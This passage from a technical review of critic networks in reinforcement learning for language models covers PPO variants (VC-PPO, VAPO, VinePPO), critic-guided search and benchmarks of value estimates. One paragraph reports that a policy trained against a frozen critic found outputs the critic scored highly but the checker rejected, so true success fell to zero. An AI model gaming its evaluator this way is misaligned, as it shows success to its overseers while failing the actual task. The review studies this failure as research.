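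A program then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A tiny change to an embedding usually leaves the tokens, and therefore the reward, exactly as they were, so the reward itself has no useful slope. The critic's prediction does. Its input is the prompt, the partly refined embeddings and the model's latest estimate of the final ones, and its output is the probability that the finished answer will pass. The policy's gradient follows from the chain rule:

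∇_θ V(s_k) = (∂V/∂s_k) (∂s_k/∂θ)

Here s_k is the state after k refinement steps. The first factor is the direction in which the embeddings should move to raise the predicted chance of success, and the second is how the embeddings change with the policy's parameters. Each update differentiates through only one refinement step, because the critic's prediction replaces all the later ones. In practice, Han and colleagues raise the log-odds of success instead of the probability, so that the gradient doesn't shrink when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

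Han and colleagues started with a copy of the policy and trained that copy as a critic on the policy's attempts. Before reinforcement learning started, they measured how well the critic's predictions matched the final reward on new problems. The table covers Game24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and a set of logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. "Picks a success" is how often the critic's top-rated attempt out of eight at a problem was correct, counting only problems with both successes and failures. A random pick would be right 53% of the time.

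| Step (of 64) | Game24: correlation | Game24: picks a success | Logic: correlation | Logic: picks a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 57% | 0.45 | 58% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 61% | 0.70 | 74% |
| 16 | 0.76 | 80% | 0.82 | 84% |
| 32 | 0.94 | 96% | 0.94 | 95% |
| 48 | 0.98 | 99% | 0.97 | 99% |

The correlation also rose on the other two tasks. On Sudoku it went from 0.48 at the first step to 0.97 at step 24 of 32. On Countdown, which is like Game24 with more numbers and a varying target, it went from 0.14 to 0.98 by step 14 of 16.

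The correlation at step 1 probably comes mostly from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, since the critic could barely rank eight attempts at the same problem. By step 48, the embeddings nearly determine the answer, so the critic's task is closer to checking than forecasting. These correlations can't be carried over to ordinary language models, which write from left to right and, halfway through an answer, have fixed the first half without having written the rest.

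Han and colleagues used steps 8 to 40 of 64 for training, because earlier states contain too little information about the outcome and later ones are too settled to change. Their best critic made a prediction at every position and averaged the predictions. The table compares it with the better of two runs that trained the same 105-million-parameter model without a critic.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Without a critic | With the critic |
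|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.8% | 42.8% | 49.7% |
| Sudoku | 64.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.2% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Game24 | 44.0% | 47.4% | 58.2% |

The critic made a clear difference on Countdown and Game24 but very little on the other two tasks. All four are synthetic puzzles with exact checkers, and Han and colleagues have not tried the method on natural-language tasks or with a learned reward model.

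They also tested freezing the critic while the policy kept learning. On Game24, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then collapsed to 0.5%. On the training problems, the critic's predicted log-odds of success rose from about 3, a probability of 95%, to more than 80, while the actual success rate fell from 78% to zero. The policy had found embeddings that the critic rated highly but the checker rejected. When they updated the critic's last layers after every policy update, as in the normal procedure, accuracy ended at 57.5%. A frozen baseline would also become less accurate, but the policy could not raise its reward by exploiting the baseline's errors, because the actual reward would still determine which answers to reinforce.

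### Choosing which programs to rewrite

A critic can also help after training, when the model is solving new problems. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system from Salesforce, used critics both during and after training. The researchers trained a small network to read a programming problem and a program and predict one of four outcomes: the program fails to compile, crashes, fails a test or passes every test.

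In training, this critic served neither as a baseline nor as an estimate of future reward. The baseline was the reward of the program that the model wrote when it always took the likeliest token. The critic instead set how much each token counted:

(R − R_b) Σ_t q_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

R_b is the baseline program's reward, and q_t is the probability the critic assigns at token t to the outcome that occurred. If a stray space prevents a program from compiling, the critic should assign a higher probability to a compile error once it reaches the space. The tokens before the space are then penalized less.

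The tests used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and a model with 770 million parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 2.00% of the problems when it wrote one program for each. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 1.62% when all tokens had equal weight, and to 1.64% when the weights declined from the start of the program to the end. With the critic's weights, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 2.20%, only 0.2 percentage points above the starting model.

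Le and colleagues trained a second critic, for use on new problems, to predict only whether a program would pass. The system writes a batch of programs and runs them on the example tests in the problem statement, and its next step depends on the results.

- If some programs pass, they may still fail the hidden tests that decide the score. The critic predicts the chance of success after each token of a passing program. The system cuts the program where this chance is highest, or earlier if the critic already considers failure likelier than success, and the model writes a new ending.
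- If every program fails, the critic selects the one most likely to pass. A separate repair model receives that program with its error message and writes corrected versions.

With 1,000 programs per problem, the model solved 17.78% of the problems without these steps, 19.36% with new endings, and 20.98% with repairs as well. Both steps also give the model more attempts, and the ablation includes no version that chooses programs or cutting points at random, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic's judgement. Sending the critic's top four programs for repair instead of one gave 20.62%. This is only weak evidence that the critic's first choice was good, because each of the four programs also received fewer repair attempts.

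### Searching before each token

PPO produces a critic that developers usually discard when training ends. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it to plan each token with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to look ahead in Go. The critic took the same input and predicted the same quantity as in training.

Before writing a token, the system runs a number of simulations. Each one follows a path of possible tokens to a point it has not tried yet, asks the critic for the value there, and updates the averages along the path. At each branch it takes the token with the highest

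Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after token a, N(s) is the number of visits to the current state, N(s, a) is the number of visits to that token, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, and shrinks as the search tries them. After the last simulation, the system chooses a token according to how often it visited each one.

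In the example, suppose c is 1 and the critic's predictions are correct and stay the same further along each path. Untried tokens start with the value of the current state, 0.27. The first six simulations go to "so" and "giving" because the policy gives them higher probabilities. The seventh goes to "but", where the critic predicts a value of 0.9, and the search keeps returning there. After 20 simulations, "so" has 4 visits, "giving" has 2 and "but" has 14. If the system samples in proportion to visits, the probability of "but" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 with no change to the model's parameters.

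The starting value of 0.27 was Liu and colleagues' main change to the standard algorithm, which starts untried tokens at zero. Values from PPO can be in the tens, and when untried tokens started at zero, the search hardly explored and tended to repeat the policy's first choice.

In one task, Liu and colleagues had a model continue a gloomy passage in a positive tone. Search guided by the critic raised the success rate by 34 percentage points over ordinary sampling from the same policy, and by 26 points on the reverse task. Human judges also preferred the results. In other tests, search reduced toxicity by 34% in relative terms and raised a chatbot's win rate in human comparisons by 5 points. On the tone task, using the critic to pick the best of 50 finished continuations helped only slightly or not at all, so the benefit seems to have come from using it while the text was still unfinished.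 Search requires more computation, since running 20 simulations for a single token means calling the policy and the critic about 20 times.

More recent methods use a critic during generation without a full search. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes one such method, Q♯, which keeps the language model frozen, trains a separate network to predict the value of each possible next token, and adds these predictions to the model's scores.

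Han and colleagues also gave their critic this second job, collecting correct answers for further training. On Countdown, the system starts four attempts at each answer, and the critic makes a prediction at every position of each attempt. Halfway through, the system keeps the attempt whose lowest prediction is highest. At each step, it also nudges the embeddings to raise this lowest prediction. Out of 50,000 practice problems, ordinary sampling with 64 refinement steps produced at least one correct answer for about 31,000, while guided sampling with 16 steps did so for nearly 38,000. After two rounds of training on the correct answers, the model trained on guided samples solved 51.4% of the test problems, compared with 45.5% for the model trained on ordinary samples.

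## Why do critics fail on long answers, and what repairs them?

Models that reason before they answer may write thousands of tokens per problem. PPO's usual settings come from work on simulated robots, video games and chatbots. In early 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance used these settings to train Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to write out long reasoning. Its answers soon became much shorter, and its score fell on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. The evaluator was a program that checked only the final answer, so shorter answers earned no extra reward. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the advantages and traced the problem to the critic.

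### A reward model is a poor starting point

The critic began as a copy of a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Because a reward model learns only from finished answers, it tends to give unfinished text a low score. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the answer gets longer, even if the reasoning is making no progress.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and none of its four steps changes its chances. The true advantage of every step is 0. A copied critic might instead produce these invented numbers:

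| Step | Prediction before the step | Average TD error | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.37 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.29 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.10 |

Every advantage is too high, and the earliest is the most inflated. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against token position and found the same pattern. They concluded that training favoured early tokens and so shortened the answers.

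An error that is the same for every possible next token cancels out of the average update, but the critic's error doesn't cancel when the model chooses between stopping and continuing. The estimate for stopping uses the actual reward, while the estimate for continuing uses the critic's predictions for unfinished text, which are too low. Suppose answering now would succeed 40% of the time and another 1,000 tokens of checking would raise this to 60%, but the critic predicts about 0.2 for any unfinished text. At λ = 0.95, predictions for the next 60 tokens make up about 95% of the estimate for continuing. Checking then appears to be worth about 0.2 and stopping 0.4, so the update favours stopping.

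### The final reward fades with distance

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) gives the final reward less weight the further a token is from the end of the answer. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 steps before the end receives about 0.6% of the reward. At 1,000 steps, the share is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the critic's predictions alone determine the token's advantage.

The critic's training has the same problem, because its targets usually come from the same calculation. Far from the end of an answer, the critic learns to match its own later predictions, which at λ = 0.95 are about 20 tokens ahead on average. If it fitted its targets perfectly but never generalised from one position to another, information about the reward would take around 500 rounds of training to reach the start of a 10,000-token answer. Real critics do generalise, but the low predictions they inherit from the reward model can still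 last a long time.

Yuan and colleagues trace the value of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their total varies widely. A language model usually receives a single reward within a fixed range. They argue that its critic can therefore be trained on noisier but less biased targets.

### The policy moves while the critic learns

Even a well-trained critic goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the policy has just become good at solving the divisibility problem by using the pattern that repeats every 15. The critic still predicts the old success rate for solutions that start this way. Its predictions lag most where the policy has improved most, so when λ is below 1, the update undervalues the method the model has just learned.

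Su and colleagues analyse this feedback in their October 2026 paper on PPO's convergence. They measure the critic's lag as the squared distance between its parameters and the best parameters for the current policy. Each policy update moves those best parameters, and the resulting lag can bias the next policy update. Their theorem limits both the average lag and how far the policy is from a point where its objective stops improving, as long as a quantity ρ is below 1. With γ = 1 and the other constants fixed,

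ρ ∝ (1 − λ^(H−1))² (η/β)²

Here H is the number of steps in an answer, η is the policy's step size and β is the critic's. The limits include a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 at ρ = 0.9. Doubling β divides ρ by four but makes the critic's updates noisier. At λ = 1, ρ is zero no matter how slowly the critic learns.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still succeed when ρ is above 1. The theorem also assumes the critic can represent the true values exactly, and doesn't cover neural networks in general. It supports giving the critic a higher learning rate, but not any particular ratio.

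A lagging critic also affects clipping, because the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. On an eight-step test problem with 64 updates per batch, Su and colleagues found that the distortion from this interaction was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect.

### VC-PPO: pretrain the critic and give it its own λ

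Yuan and colleagues published their repair, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), in March 2025. Before training the policy, they freeze it, sample answers from it and train the critic on the actual final rewards (λ = 1). They continue until the critic's loss is low and its explained variance is high. *T1* (2026), which describes an agent trained with a similar warm-up, defines explained variance as the fraction of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. A critic that always predicted the average return would score 0.

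During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and then which tokens improve the chances of success. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) provides evidence that a much simpler fix can sometimes be enough. A randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse at once. Either a warm-up phase or setting the critic's initial bias to 0.1 prevented this, and learning was faster with the bias because policy training could start immediately. A flat prediction at roughly the right level avoids the slope that a copied reward model creates, but the paper still recommends a warm-up in case the chosen level is wrong.

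The other half of VC-PPO is using λ = 1 for the critic and λ = 0.95 for the policy, which keeps the policy's estimates less noisy. Yuan and colleagues argue that this split adds no bias. They write the policy's advantage as a weighted average of k-step estimates minus the prediction for the current state. Subtracting that prediction doesn't change the average update, by the baseline proof, so they conclude that any value function could replace it without adding bias.

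That conclusion is too strong because the k-step estimates also contain predictions for later states in the answer. Errors in those predictions can bias the update when λ is below 1, as in the earlier example of a harmless addition. The split adds no new source of bias, and it may reduce the existing bias if training the critic on actual rewards makes it more accurate.

### How much VC-PPO gained

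With a length limit of 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9% on AIME and ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, a difference of about 36 points. Yuan and colleagues report a larger rise, from 5.6% to 49.0%, because they compare PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000.

The paper also compares VC-PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO scored 35.8% at 8,000 tokens and 38.9% at 16,000, against 48.8% for VC-PPO in the same table. This advantage didn't extend to other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%. On programming problems, VC-PPO scored 12.8% and GRPO 12.6%. Most of the training problems were mathematical.

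With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the policy's λ made a large difference at the 8,000-token limit:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

Even at λ = 0.99, the reward's weight falls to 37% over 100 tokens and to 0.004% over 1,000, so the advantages for most tokens in a long answer depended almost entirely on the critic. Since these runs beat λ = 1, the pretrained critic must have provided useful information. But Qi, Zhou and Lee found λ = 1 more stable than 0.99, so the best setting evidently depends on the rest of the system.

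The ablation of VC-PPO's two parts is harder to interpret. According to the text, removing either part lowers performance, but the table has no result for removing pretraining. Without the split, the AIME score is 29.4%. That score and the science score both match the run with λ = 1 for the policy, which suggests that the run without the split used λ = 1 for both networks, not 0.95. If so, the experiment shows that the policy benefits from a λ below 1, but it doesn't test whether fading rewards harm the critic.

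### VAPO: let λ depend on length

A month later, another ByteDance team that included Yuan published a successor. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept pretraining and the separate λ for the critic, and changed the policy's λ with the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here l is the number of tokens and α is a constant, which they set to 0.05. They argue that any fixed λ makes estimates too noisy for short answers or too biased for long ones. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so the formula sets their sum to αl, a fixed share of the answer's length.

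Later papers have used the same formula with larger constants. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, used 0.2 for a comparison, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, chose 1.5. The constant matters a great deal:

| Rule | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the reward at the first of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
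| α = 0.05 (VAPO) | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| α = 0.2 (Gong and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.007 |
| α = 1.5 (S3AC) | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

VAPO's setting helps tokens near the end. In a 10,000-token answer, a token 100 steps before the end receives 82% of the reward instead of 0.6%, but the opening still depends on the critic. S3AC's setting is much closer to λ = 1 and gives every token at least half of the reward.

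VAPO reached 60% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO from the same base model. Three repeated runs peaked at 60–61%. Yue and colleagues then removed each of their seven changes in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Pretraining the critic | 11% |
| Separate λ = 1 for the critic | 33% |
| Length-dependent λ for the policy | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit (1.28 instead of 1.2) | 46% |
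| Equal weight for every token, not every answer | 53% |
| Extra imitation of the model's own correct answers | 54% |
| Sixteen answers to each of 512 prompts, not one to each of 8,192 | 55% |

The first three changes concern the critic or how far the policy relies on it, and the other four could be used without a critic. Pretraining mattered most, because without it answers collapsed as in ordinary PPO. Removing pretraining is also the test missing from the VC-PPO paper. But the higher clipping limit, which doesn't need a critic, mattered almost as much as the length-dependent λ. The drops in score from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, although the total gain was only 55, so the changes depend on one another and none has a fixed share of the improvement.

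The same caution applies to the comparison with DAPO, a method without a critic that scored 50%. VAPO took its clipping limit and token weighting from DAPO but added the imitation term. Without that term, VAPO's lead over DAPO was four points instead of ten.

### Small critics, unfinished answers and segments

A full-size critic roughly doubles the number of parameters in training. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO; Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses small critics instead. It found that a single critic with 1.7 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion parameters but not one with 14 billion. Two such critics, with their predictions averaged, could guide the larger policy.

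Adding a second critic helped little at first, because both critics started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same data and made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each critic on a different half of the answers to every prompt. Some of the critics' errors then differed, so averaging their predictions reduced those errors. Averaging also worked better than taking the lower of the two predictions, which is a standard precaution against overestimated values in other areas of reinforcement learning.

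The full method scored about 3 points more than GRPO with a 14-billion-parameter policy, but this lead can't be credited to better value predictions alone, because the method also used the critics' disagreement in two other ways. It dropped the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the critics agreed most, which added about 6 points in a separate test that reused each answer four times. It also excluded the 20% of tokens on which they disagreed most from the bonus for varied token choices, which added about 7 points in another test. The time saving is clearer, at about 20 seconds per training step compared with a full-size critic.

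T-PPO, the time-saving method from the previous section, comes from *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It trained the policy on 8,000-token portions of answers that could run to 24,000 tokens, but trained the critic only on finished answers and their actual rewards. Where the system interrupts an answer, it assumes that one more token would not change the value, so the last TD error is zero. With λ = 0.95, this assumption hardly affects tokens far from the cut, because later errors fade before reaching them. VC-PPO removes this fading from the critic's training, but it is useful here. T-PPO scored 62% on AIME 2024, two points above VAPO's published result, a difference of less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

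Gong and colleagues at Tencent instead changed where λ applies. Most tokens in a phrase are predictable and contribute little to the outcome, yet ordinary GAE shrinks the reward's weight at every one of them. Segmental Advantage Estimation starts a new segment wherever the model chose a token to which it had given a probability below 0.2. It applies λ only at these boundaries:

Â_t = δ_t + λ_t Â_{t+1}

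λ_t is λ if the next token starts a new segment and 1 otherwise. With λ = 0.95 and 50 boundaries, the reward reaches the start of the answer at about 8% of its size, however many tokens the segments contain.

Gong and colleagues pretrained the critic in every PPO run and kept the other settings the same, so this comparison isolates the advantage estimate better than most. Using Qwen3-8B, they averaged scores over four sets of competition problems:

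| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO (400 steps, before its performance collapsed) | 38.08% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 38.76% |
| PPO, length-dependent λ | 38.89% |
| PPO, segments | 40.98% |

The length-dependent λ barely improved on λ = 1 here, although it had a 15-point effect in VAPO. Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments tighten a bound on the bias, but only for segments of equal length, which did not make training more efficient in preliminary experiments. The benefit therefore seems to depend on placing the boundaries at uncertain tokens, which the proof doesn't cover.

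### What the repairs leave unsolved

Training the critic at λ = 1 keeps the reward from fading but, as the earlier decomposition of the loss showed, penalises differences between predictions within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* identifies a second reason these predictions become similar. Neighbouring states share almost all their text, so they produce similar gradients, and thousands of similar updates pull their predictions together. Its remedy is to apply the critic's loss to only three widely spaced states per answer. This made the predictions vary more within an answer and improved the trained policies at both sizes tested, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

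Pretraining the critic on a single policy has a different weakness, because a weak policy produces few long answers that are also correct. S3AC, published by Shen and colleagues in October 2026, pools answers from policies of different strengths. It also corrects a problem with the critic's new output layer, which at first has much larger gradients than the rest of the network. The usual limit on the total gradient then shrinks every update, including the already small ones to the layers that process the text. S3AC starts the output layer with very small parameters and raises the limit from 1 to 10. To keep up with the policy, the critic has five times the policy's learning rate and trains on each batch twice.

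Shen and colleagues compared S3AC with an updated version of GRPO. On a 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 80.5% over seven benchmarks, against 76.4% for GRPO, but it also used the critic to choose training prompts of medium difficulty. On a 397-billion-parameter model, S3AC sampled prompts uniformly and averaged 87.3% over five benchmarks, against 85.1% for GRPO. The second comparison is better evidence for the value of the critic's advantage estimates, because the critic did not also choose the prompts.

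*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability on long answers to the way PPO updates the policy rather than to the critic, and reports less instability when each update is small and has little noise. Qi, Zhou and Lee's results partly support this, since training with PPO's original clipping rule collapsed even at λ = 1. But VAPO's score fell from 60% to 11% without critic pretraining, although both runs used the same rule for updating the policy, so the critic's starting point matters too. The two findings are compatible if smaller policy updates give a poor critic time to improve before the policy has changed much, which is consistent with Su and colleagues' ratio of step sizes.

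## How well do critics' predictions match the rewards that follow?

Most of the evidence for fixes such as VC-PPO and VAPO is the trained policy's score, which depends on much more than the critic. A direct test compares the critic's prediction for a partial answer with a Monte Carlo estimate, the average reward over many sampled continuations of that answer.

### Three measures of accuracy

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the critic's prediction and the sampled value. If a critic predicts 0.5 and 0.7 for two states whose sampled values are 0.3 and 0.8, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.15.

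Explained variance compares the critic's squared errors with those of a constant prediction:

EV = 1 − Σ (x_i − V̂_i)² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

V̂_i is the critic's prediction for state i, x_i is the quantity it should match, and x̄ is the average of the x_i. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0. Some researchers use sampled values for x_i, and others use the rewards of single attempts. Suppose half the states have a value of 0.4 and half have a value of 0.6. A critic that predicts these values perfectly scores 1 against the values but only 0.04 against the rewards, because most of the variation in the rewards comes from chance.

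In a ranking test, the policy writes several possible next steps from the same point, and the critic should give the highest value to the one most likely to succeed. A critic whose predictions are all 0.2 too low can still pass, while one that gives every next step the same value can fail even if its error is small. Such failures bias the update when λ is below 1.

None of these measures can detect a faulty evaluator, because the sampled values contain the same fault.

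### VinePPO: 256 continuations from every step

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) applied all three measures to critics trained with PPO. They tested RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the fading of rewards over thousands of tokens did not affect the results. They also tuned PPO's settings and found that λ = 1 worked best.

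They divided each answer into reasoning steps and sampled 256 continuations from each one. The average reward served as the ground truth, with a standard error of at most 0.03. They compared it with the critic's prediction and with the average of a separate, much smaller sample, normally nine continuations. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH:

| Test | PPO's critic | Small sample of continuations |
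|---|---|---|
| Within 0.05 of the ground truth | Rises to 65% during training | 70–90% throughout |
| Picks the best of five next steps | Near chance for most of training | High accuracy throughout |
| Error as the answer proceeds | Grows | Shrinks |

The critic often gave high values to states from which the model almost never succeeded, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded.

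In the first row, nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. For a true value of 1/3, the estimate falls that close only 27% of the time. An accuracy of 70–90% is therefore possible only if at least half of the states had values close to 0 or 1. This is consistent with the paper's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success. The critic's 65% accuracy therefore includes many states where the outcome was almost certain, and it may have been less accurate on undecided states.

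Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic does better early in an answer because the opening steps resemble text it has already trained on, while later steps are more varied. A simpler possibility is that the critic bases its predictions only on the problem. At the start of an answer, the value of a state is the model's success rate on that problem, and it moves towards 0 or 1 as the answer proceeds. Such a critic would therefore make larger errors later on, even if the later text were just as familiar.

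### What training gained from sampled values

The researchers then removed the critic from training. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine extra continuations from each step of a training answer and uses their average reward as the value. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage.

VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO with both models on both sets of problems, with a larger lead on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. It also reached higher test accuracy than PPO for the same accuracy on the training problems. The extra sampling made each training step slower, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in less time overall:

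| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8× | 1.5× |

The time reduction for the smaller model doesn't quite fit the other figures. With those average step times, taking one-ninth as many steps would cut the time by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0.

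In a test with the smaller model, accuracy improved as the number of continuations per step rose from one to three to nine. Training was also fastest overall with nine, because the better updates made up for the slower steps. Another test raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers more varied. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, while PPO diverged at the highest one. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the divergence to the critic having to generalise over more kinds of text.

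PPO and VinePPO differ in how they use values as well as in how they estimate them, although the VinePPO paper says that only the estimation differs. PPO at λ = 1 uses its critic only as a baseline, whereas VinePPO computes advantages as at λ = 0, which removes random variation from later steps. PPO couldn't safely do the same, because its critic ranks possible next steps barely better than chance. VinePPO's gain therefore shows what accurate values make possible, but not how much improvement would come from using them only as a better baseline.

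### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to compare critics with other ways of estimating values. They froze a policy, collected its partial answers and sampled 20 continuations from each to get a reference value. They kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

The paper's main test of critics used Qwen2.5-1.5B as both the policy and the starting point for the critic. It covered about 5,000 partial answers to about 1,000 mathematics problems whose solutions contain many intermediate numbers. The simplest method compared was GRPO's baseline, which uses the average reward of 40 answers to a problem as the prediction for every partial answer to that problem. The table gives mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

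| Method | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, on unseen data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it was trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Group average | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The group average doesn't depend on λ, so its two entries are the same. On unseen data, the critic did about as well as the group average, and training on the same data helped only a little. The critic's predictions also clustered tightly around the group average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic gives no more guidance than GRPO's baseline.

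That conclusion holds for choosing between steps, but the critic is more useful as a baseline than it suggests. On unseen data, the critic came as close as the group average, which needs 40 attempts at each problem, without training on any of those attempts. Its errors were also lower at λ = 1 than at 0.95 in both rows, which is consistent with the recommendation in VC-PPO to train the critic on actual rewards.

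### How much of the error is sampling noise?

With only 20 continuations, the reference value for a state with true value p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/20), or 0.11 when p is 0.5. Even a perfect critic would therefore have a measured error above zero.

The benchmark's own results give a way to estimate this noise. They include the error from using the outcome of a single continuation as the prediction. That outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If v is the reference value, the average error is

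E|X − v| = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v

which averages to 2p(1 − p), because the reference is right on average. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the closest model for which the benchmark has this figure, the single-continuation error on the same kind of problem was 0.194. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.097.

The expected noise depends on how the values are distributed. If some states have a value of 0.5 and the rest are certain to succeed or fail, a perfect critic would score about 0.034. If p(1 − p) is the same for every state, it would score about 0.055.

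These amounts can't simply be subtracted from the critic's score, because independent errors partly cancel. Their squares add, at least roughly:

√(0.161² − 0.055²) ≈ 0.15

Sampling noise therefore accounts for about 0.01 of the critic's error of 0.161 on unseen data. The same correction lowers the group average's error from 0.164 to about 0.155, so the two errors remain close.

This estimate is rough, partly because the single-continuation figures are noisy. In one test, the average of two continuations had a larger error than a single one, which can't be true on average. But even if every state had a value of 0.5, the noise would be only 0.088 and the critic's corrected error would still be about 0.135, so most of the measured error comes from the critic.

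### Numca and Hista

Chen and colleagues also propose two estimators that need neither a critic nor extra continuations. Both compare the answers the model has already written for the same problem.

Numca (numerical milestone credit assignment) groups partial answers by the numbers they contain. In the divisibility problem, a partial answer containing 1,683 and 1,050 belongs to a different group from one that also contains 315. Each group's value is the average final reward of the answers that pass through it, so value should rise when an answer finds the overlap.

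Hista (hidden state based state value estimation) can be used on problems without numbers. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. To compare two partial answers, it matches each hidden state in the longer one to the closest in the shorter one and adds up the distances. The value of a partial answer is then a weighted average of the final rewards of its nearest neighbours:

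V(s) = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/distance(s, s_i)

Here are the errors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in five subject areas:

| Method | Maths with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic, on data it was trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
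| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

Numca was the most accurate on the problems it was designed for and about as accurate as the group average on others. Hista was more accurate than the critic in every area and about as accurate as sampling two continuations from each state. It also had smaller errors than the group average in tests on other Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

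Chen and colleagues prove that a weighted average like Hista's has no more bias than the group average, but the proof assumes that the weights shift the estimate in the right direction and by no more than twice the original bias. This assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence.

Using these values as baselines creates another problem, because they include the reward of the answer that the method is assessing. If no other answer is similar, the value equals that reward and the advantage is zero. The earlier proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged doesn't apply, because this baseline depends on tokens that come later in the answer.

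The gains in training were small. Numca raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 54.1% with GRPO to 55.5%. Adding Hista to DAPO, the critic-free method from the comparison with VAPO, raised the averages of five Qwen2.5 base models by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On four Qwen3 base models, the change ranged from a 0.4-point loss to a 2.3-point gain. Hista added less than a second to each training step.

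### A critic can explain 81% of the variance and still not rank steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured explained variance to check that their critics were well trained, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. These values seem to conflict with the critics' near-chance ranking accuracy in the same paper, and with the benchmark result that a critic is no better than the group average.

Suppose that a model succeeds 5% of the time on half of its prompts and 95% of the time on the other half. A critic ignores the answer and predicts 0.05 or 0.95 depending on the prompt. Overall, half of the attempts succeed, so the variance of the rewards is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The critic's average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both kinds of prompt:

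EV = 1 − 0.0475/0.25 = 0.81

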